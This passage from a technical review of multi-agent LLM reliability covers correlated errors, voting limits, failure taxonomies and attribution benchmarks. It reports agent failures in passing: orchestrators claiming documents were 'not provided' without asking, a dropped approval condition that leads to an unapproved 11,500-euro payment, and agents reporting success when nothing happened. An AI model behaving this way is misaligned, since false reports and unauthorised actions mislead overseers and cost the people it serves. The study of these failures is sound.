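Other studies suggest that the choice of company does matter a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also between the more accurate models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on a mixture of subjects and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. On a harder exam, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Errors can still be highly correlated between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among human forecasters.

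### What a vote can and can't remove

Some designs rely on many copies of a model to outvote occasional mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that calls with different random seeds fail independently. Different seeds vary a model's wording and some of its mistakes, but every copy has the same training, so the copies can still make the same mistakes.

Suppose 5 percent of invoices contain sums written as "12.400", and an invoice reader misreads 80 percent of these but only 2 percent of ordinary ones. One reader fails on 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 5.9 percent of invoices. A majority vote among a hundred copies would correct nearly every error on the ordinary invoices but misread nearly all the others, so it would still fail on about 5 percent. Anchan and Sen prove in general that, as the number of copies grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of jobs on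 which a single copy is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the share on which it is equally likely to be either.

Using different models lowers this limit only if they fail on different jobs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3 percent on a benchmark, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

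The step that combines the answers can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, write the failure rate of a vote among three agents as

v + (1 − v)Φ,

where v is the chance that the voting step itself fails and Φ the chance that at least two agents do. However many agents a designer adds, the system can't fail less often than v.

They tested this on a system that reads official web pages and lists the hazard warnings for a chemical, using nine substances and ten runs each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87, a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 90, and the vote failed in 1 of 90. Voting was much more reliable than the weakest model but no better than the strongest. If the voting step failed 5 percent of the time, the system's estimated failure rate would be 8.3 to 10.8 percent, hardly better than the 8.2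 to 12.6 percent for Gemini alone. Nine substances are too few to rank the systems reliably, but the best single agent is the right baseline, because a firm that decided against voting would use that agent.

### A floor from measured combinations

Between assuming independence and assuming nothing, a tester can measure how often agents succeed together. With four agents, each job produces one of 16 patterns of success and failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues let Q stand for any way of assigning probabilities to those patterns, and calculate

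L = min { Q(all four succeed) : Q agrees with every measured rate, within its margin of error }.

This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that software solves in milliseconds at this size. It finds the lowest success rate, L, across every form of dependence that the measurements allow. If the margins of error hold, the true form of dependence is among these, so the true success rate can't be below L. The number of possible combinations of success and failure doubles with each added agent, so the method doesn't suit a chain of fifty.

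The researchers tried it on 717 missions with four copies of one model. They used ten success rates, covering each single agent and each pair, to show that all four must succeed together on at least 24.55 percent of the missions. Adding the rates for the four possible groups of three raised this lower bound to 41.16 percent. All four actually succeeded on 53.28 percent.

When a firm can run the whole system, it should count how often the system succeeds. With 382 successes in 717 missions, the usual calculation for a proportion gives a lower bound of about 50 percent on the success rate, which is higher than the bound from the linear program. The linear program is for cases where only parts of the system have run together, perhaps because a full run would move real money.

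Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence to measurements of single agents and pairs can overstate the reliability of the whole system. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case with three agents where such a model matches every single and paired rate exactly but estimates the chance that all three succeed at 39.2 percent, when the true figure is 33.0 percent. A lower bound from the fitted model, meant to be valid 95 percent of the time, was valid in 72 of 200 simulated tests with 250 missions each. With 2,000 missions each, it was valid in only 2 of 200, because the extra data narrowed the margin of error around the wrong estimate. The linear program's lower bound was valid in every test.

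That case was designed to cause trouble, but real models show something similar. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen problems give only a rough estimate, but underestimating how often every model fails is dangerous for anyone relying on at least one agent to be right.

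### Predicting how far an error spreads

All these calculations treat an agent's result as a success or a failure. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how much of an error remains in the final answer. Its method, REPA, runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an error planted in the input. A language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs in factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance.

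From these scores REPA fits two tables of numbers for each agent. One, A, gives the effect of the planted error and of earlier agents' outputs on the agent's input. The other, M, gives the effect of the input on the agent's own output. With f for the differences that arrive from outside and from earlier agents,

input difference = A f

output difference = M × input difference.

REPA uses each agent's predicted output to calculate the next agent's output, until it reaches the final result. Suppose there is only one kind of error. If the invoice reader's output differs by 0.5, the orchestrator's handoff carries over 0.8 of that difference, and the payment agent passes on half of what it receives, then the predicted difference in the final result is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If an error can reach the final result by several routes, the contributions from those routes add up.

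On questions that require combining several documents, REPA's predictions of how strongly errors would spread under each condition had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured values for three Qwen models. A regression straight from the planted error to the final answer, which ignores the agents in between, had a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. Across ten subject areas, REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. For questions about photosynthesis, REPA ranked the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its average error in predicting the size of the effect was 0.39.

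REPA is therefore better suited to choosing between layouts than to predicting a failure rate, and its scores aren't probabilities of failure. The language model that did the scoring also received information about which error the researchers had planted. It was instructed not to treat this information as evidence, but having it may still have made the measurements tidier than they should be.

The same experiments bear on how much context agents should share. When the planted factual error was in the input that all agents shared, average accuracy across six layouts fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. An error in text that every agent reads can make them fail together, and adding reviewers who read the same text does little to prevent this.

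### Why an estimate lapses

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their guarantees to the model versions, the mix of tasks and the layout that produced the data. Changing any of these can change the result even if every contract stays the same.

Changing the model in one role can change the success rate of an agent in another. In one set of tests, Mistral Small failed on 37.2 percent of missions when it received work from a copy of itself, but on only 5.9 percent when it received work from the much stronger Grok 4.5. An agent's failure rate in one system may therefore not hold in another. An upgrade can also increase dependence between agents, for instance if a firm moves its writer and its reviewer to the same new model.

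A system's average failure rate depends on the mix of tasks it receives. In the test on chemicals, the small Qwen model never failed on substances with one hazard warning and failed in 30 of 70 runs on those with several. Its expected failure rate is therefore 34 percent if substances with several warnings make up 80 percent of requests, and under 9 percent if they make up 20 percent.

Even a brief change in the system's layout can affect its reliability. The vote failed only once in that test, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, so one omitted warning was enough to make the vote fail. The formula for a three-model vote doesn't cover that case. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend testing the fallback as part of the system and repeating the whole assessment before release whenever a model, a prompt or the mix of requests changes.

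A firm can gather evidence from live work between releases, but if it watches the success rate and stops when the rate looks good, it will too often pass a system that isn't reliable enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a running score that accounts for this repeated checking. To certify a success rate above 80 percent, the software starts the score at 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, and passes the system if the score reaches 20. A system whose chance of success never exceeds 80 percent on any job has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing, however often the firm checks the score. Twenty-six successes in a row are enough to pass, and each failure cancels about six successes.

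A pass is permanent, however, because the certificate records that the score once reached the threshold. When the researchers followed a pass with 340 failures in a row, the certificate correctly stayed in place. A firm that uses this method has to start a new score after every change and keep a separate alarm for recent failures.

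## Tracing a failure to its cause

The agent that makes the visible mistake may have done its job correctly on a faulty handoff. If the orchestrator tells the payment agent that a manager has approved an invoice when the manager hasn't, the payment agent sends the money. Rewriting the payment agent's prompt would not fix the cause. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. Someone who saw only that answer could easily have blamed the program.

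### The first catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to sort such failures systematically. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems, with an average of more than 15,000 lines per trace. They started without categories, labelled whatever went wrong, and revised the labels until further traces added nothing new. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 types of failure in three groups.

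| Group | Types, with their share of all labelled failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), acting outside the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
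| Checking the work (23.5%) | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

To test the definitions, three experts labelled traces separately and then discussed their differences. They reached a high agreement of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, but on only 15 traces. A language model labelled the larger set of 1,642 traces used for the shares in the table. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and it missed 23 percent of the failures they had marked.

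Five of the types concern the passing of context: losing history, restarting, not asking, ignoring and withholding. They account for about 15 percent of the failures. The true share is probably higher, because the labels describe only what is visible in the trace. For example, if an agent breaks a rule it never received, the failure is labelled "breaking the task's requirements". The checking group is also relevant to interface contracts.

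A fault labeled in a failed run may not be the reason the run failed. In the MetaGPT system, agents broke the task's requirements in 33.3 percent of successful runs and 16.7 percent of failed ones.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems. In ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company. It originally succeeded on 8 of 32 small programs (25.0 percent). New prompts that let only senior roles end a discussion and told reviewers to look for edge cases raised that to 11 (34.4 percent). A redesign that kept the agents working until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied with every review raised it to 13 (40.6 percent). On a set of mathematics problems, a better prompt raised the other system's score with GPT-4 from 84.75 to 89.75 percent, but splitting the work among three specialised agents raised it only to 85.50 percent, a gain that chance could explain.

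Most of these traces came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other older models, so the shares are mainly of historical interest. The weakness in checking persists in newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents on three of them and found that incorrect checks distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other type of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checks occurred in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones.

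In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or firms and kept private records. The researchers found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Orchestrating agents reported documents as "not provided" when they had never contacted the agent that held them. Price ceilings and approval requirements dropped out of delegated tasks, as they did in the handoff experiments. The study relied heavily on automatic tagging, and its conclusions concern which failures occur, not how often. Still, it gives little reason to think that better models have eliminated interface failures.

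### Automatic attribution

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to get language models to name the agent and step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Its target is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. If Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and τ₍ₜ₎ is the failed run τ after someone corrects step t, the decisive step is

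t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ₍ₜ₎) = 0 }.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling these runs and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. Using language models, Zhang and colleagues correctly identified the agent responsible for a failure at most 53.5 percent of the time, and the exact step at most 14.2 percent of the time.

The answer also depends on what "responsible" means. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark built from 220 failed runs. It labels a later agent responsible if that agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it. Suppose the invoice reader misreads "12.400" and a reviewer approves the figure. The reader would be responsible under Who&When and the reviewer under TraceElephant, though a firm may want to repair both.

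Who&When records only what agents produced, without the prompts and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When impossible to attribute reliably. They also gave an investigating agent different amounts of information on TraceElephant.

| Information available | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
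| Full trace, with inputs and system details | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace, and the ability to rerun parts of it | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Complete records helped in tracing failures far more than a better method usually does, but early mistakes remained hard to find. In one system, the investigator found 52 percent of the errors made in the last third of a run but only 8 percent of those made in the first third, because a bad plan may look reasonable until later steps fail.

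In one of the tests in *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that reads one step at a time found the exact step in 27.2 percent of Who&When cases and came within three steps in 60.9 percent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has the best reported step accuracy, beating the previous best by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the benchmark's two parts. Its method works backwards from the visible failure and marks where an error began, which agents passed it on and whether it was corrected. It then uses a language model to judge which single repair would have made the run succeed.

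Guo and colleagues' method, BLADE, uses a model to judge whether the receiver in each important handoff used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired it. Over 1,228 failed runs, this located the faulty step more accurately than reading the whole trace at once, by 2.2 to 11.1 points across test sets. Information about which steps depended on which gave mixed results. Adding the judgments about how agents used the information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets where the researchers tested it, which suggests that handoffs are a good place to look for the cause of a failure.

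Some high scores on newer benchmarks are weaker evidence of skill at tracing failures than they seem. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026), each made by planting one error in a successful run. This makes the cause certain but can leave clues in the wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found 58.8 percent of the planted errors. A simple classifier found all of them, though it looked only at the words of one step at a time and couldn't compare a step with earlier ones.

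In those runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on the benchmark's answers scored at least 99.7 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7 percent of planted errors but only 20.0 percent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural ones. For now, a model's verdict is useful mainly for deciding which steps an engineer should examine first.

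### What the records can prove

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, starts from a different problem: what evidence would justify saying that a particular mechanism failed? Han's answer is a diagnostic contract, which defines a violation and lists the records that can establish one. Let E be the available records and W(E) the set of all runs that could have produced them. The verdict is

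- supported, if every run in W(E) breaks the rule;
- ruled out, if no run in W(E) breaks it;
- unknown, otherwise.

Losing records can only make W(E) larger, so it can change a verdict to "unknown" but never to the opposite verdict. Han wrote contracts for four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Violation | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Information an agent needs is missing from its input | The exact input the agent received |
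| Acceptance of evidence | The system accepts or weighs a report against its own rules | The decision to accept it, and the report's origin |
| Shared state | An accepted item is lost, out of date or overwritten | The state before and after the update |
| Action | The system doesn't carry out a correct decision | The submitted action and its receipt |

To create cases with a known cause, Han froze a run just before one of these mechanisms acted and continued it in three branches, with the mechanism intact, broken, or restored. The branches shared the same history, so earlier messages couldn't explain any difference in their results.

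The system still gave the right answer in 43 of 72 runs where the rule for accepting evidence was broken. In one of these runs, two independent reports with a weight of 2 each supported the right answer, and two copies of a single news story with a weight of 3 each supported the wrong one. Under the rule, copies count once, so the right answer should have won 4 to 3. The broken step counted both copies and favored the wrong answer 6 to 4, but the next agent noticed the duplication and corrected it. Investigating only failed runs would miss the fault in these 43. Breaking any of the other three mechanisms always led to a wrong answer, but only because the tasks could not be solved any other way.

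Han then used a language model to diagnose the broken runs. It identified 26.4 percent of the faults from the agents' public outputs and 63.2 percent when it also had the internal records. With an ordinary prompt, it still gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases after Han deleted the decisive records. A prompt that stated the contracts reduced this to 53 of 533, although more than a fifth of that prompt's outputs were unusable. With this prompt, deleting irrelevant records left the verdict unchanged in all 287 pairs of cases from the benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 pairs from a system built by other developers. A firm should therefore test an automatic diagnoser on its own system, with faults it has planted.

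When Han applied the contracts to 156 released traces from TraceElephant, none contained the records needed to establish a violation of any of the four mechanisms. The verdict was "unknown" for 147 traces, and the other 9 only ruled out a narrow kind of delivery failure. TraceElephant is unusually complete because it includes every agent's full input, but an input doesn't show why the system accepted a report, or what a shared record contained before an agent changed it.

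### What a trace must record

TraceElephant's fields and Han's four kinds of evidence, with a few additions for replay, give the following list.

- The user's request word for word, and the rules in force at the time.
- Each agent's model version, settings, prompt, tools and permissions, and the version of the system's code.
- For every step, its number, the agent, and the complete input as the model received it, after any filtering or compaction.
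- The complete output, and every tool call with its arguments, result and status.
- Which reports the system accepted or rejected, under which rule, and where each came from.
- The contents and version of each shared record before and after every change.
- A receipt for each outside action, tied to the request that caused it.
- What each log covers, so that an engineer knows whether a missing entry counts as a verified negative.

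Chen and colleagues collected most of their data with software that sits between the agents and the model and copies every request and response, so they didn't have to change the agents. As with other logs, only engineers and auditors should have access to these traces.

### An invoice paid without approval

Han's branches suggest a procedure that works on ordinary failures too.

1. Confirm the original requirement from its source, and check that the run really broke it.
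2. Follow the requirement forward through the trace to the last message that still carried it. The next message is the first suspect.
3. Replay the run from that point with one change, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Repeat both the changed and the unchanged replay often enough to rule out chance.

Suppose the payment agent paid invoice 2304, for 11,500 euros, before the firm adopted its contract, and the manager says nobody approved the payment. The engineer first checks that the 10,000-euro limit applied that day and that no approval exists under another invoice number. The engineer then finds these messages in the trace.

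| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| 5 | The manager to the orchestrator: "Happy to approve 2304 once I've seen the delivery note." |
| 9 | The orchestrator's summary of its own history: "Manager happy to approve 2304." |
| 10 | The orchestrator to the payment agent: "The manager has approved invoice 2304. Please pay 11,500 euros." |
| 12 | The payment agent sends the order to the bank. |

Message 5 is the last to include the manager's condition, so the engineer suspects that the summary in message 9 left it out. The engineer restores the shared records to their state at message 9, connects a simulated bank and continues the run from there. The system pays in 17 of 20 replays with the original summary, but in only 1 of 20 with the missing words put back. If the words made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tests.

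The engineer also replays the run 20 times from just before the summary, without changing anything, and the orchestrator drops the condition in only 3 of the replays. At these rates, a new run would make the unapproved payment about 17 percent of the time (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.05). If the engineer had rewritten the payment agent's prompt and run the job once more, the problem would have seemed fixed about five times in six, even if the new prompt had no effect.

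Tracing a rare failure takes more replays. If unchanged replays fail 10 percent of the time, 20 changed replays in a row would all succeed 12 percent of the time even if the change had no effect. It takes 29 replays to bring that below 5 percent.

A second change may work just as well as the first. Suppose the engineer keeps the faulty summary but adds code that looks up the manager's approval before any payment above the limit, and the system then pays in none of 20 replays. Under Who&When's definition, the summary is still the decisive error because it came first. The check before payment is the better repair because it also catches approval errors with other causes. Rule R2 of the firm's later contract requires such a check. In other cases, either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, so the engineer has to correct both. Han tested only one broken mechanism at a time.

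The table below gives a starting point for other symptoms. Each test changes or compares one thing.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks a rule that isn't in its input | A handoff or summary dropped the rule | Replay with the rule restored word for word |
| An agent breaks a rule that is in its input | A conflicting instruction, or the agent's own error | Replay with the conflicting instruction removed. If nothing changes, suspect the agent. |
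| A value has the right format but is wrong | An agent misread the source, or two agents define the field differently | Compare the value with the source document, then with both agents' definitions |
| Two agents do the same work, or neither does | The instructions set no boundary between them | Replay with one named owner for the disputed part |
| Each agent's change is correct, but the shared record is wrong | A stale read or lost update | Compare the version each agent read with the version it overwrote |
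| Several agents agree on something false | They copied one contaminated entry | Replay with that entry removed |
| An agent's decision depends on something no message told it | A hidden channel | Keep the messages fixed and isolate one shared resource at a time |
| The system reports success, but nothing happened | An agent took an accepted order for a completed one | Compare the report with the outside service's receipt |
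| A reviewer approves faulty work | The reviewer lacks the requirement, or checks only the surface | Plant a known fault, and test the reviewer with and without the requirement |
| Failures begin after an update | A new model, prompt or field definition | Run the same recorded inputs through the old and new versions |
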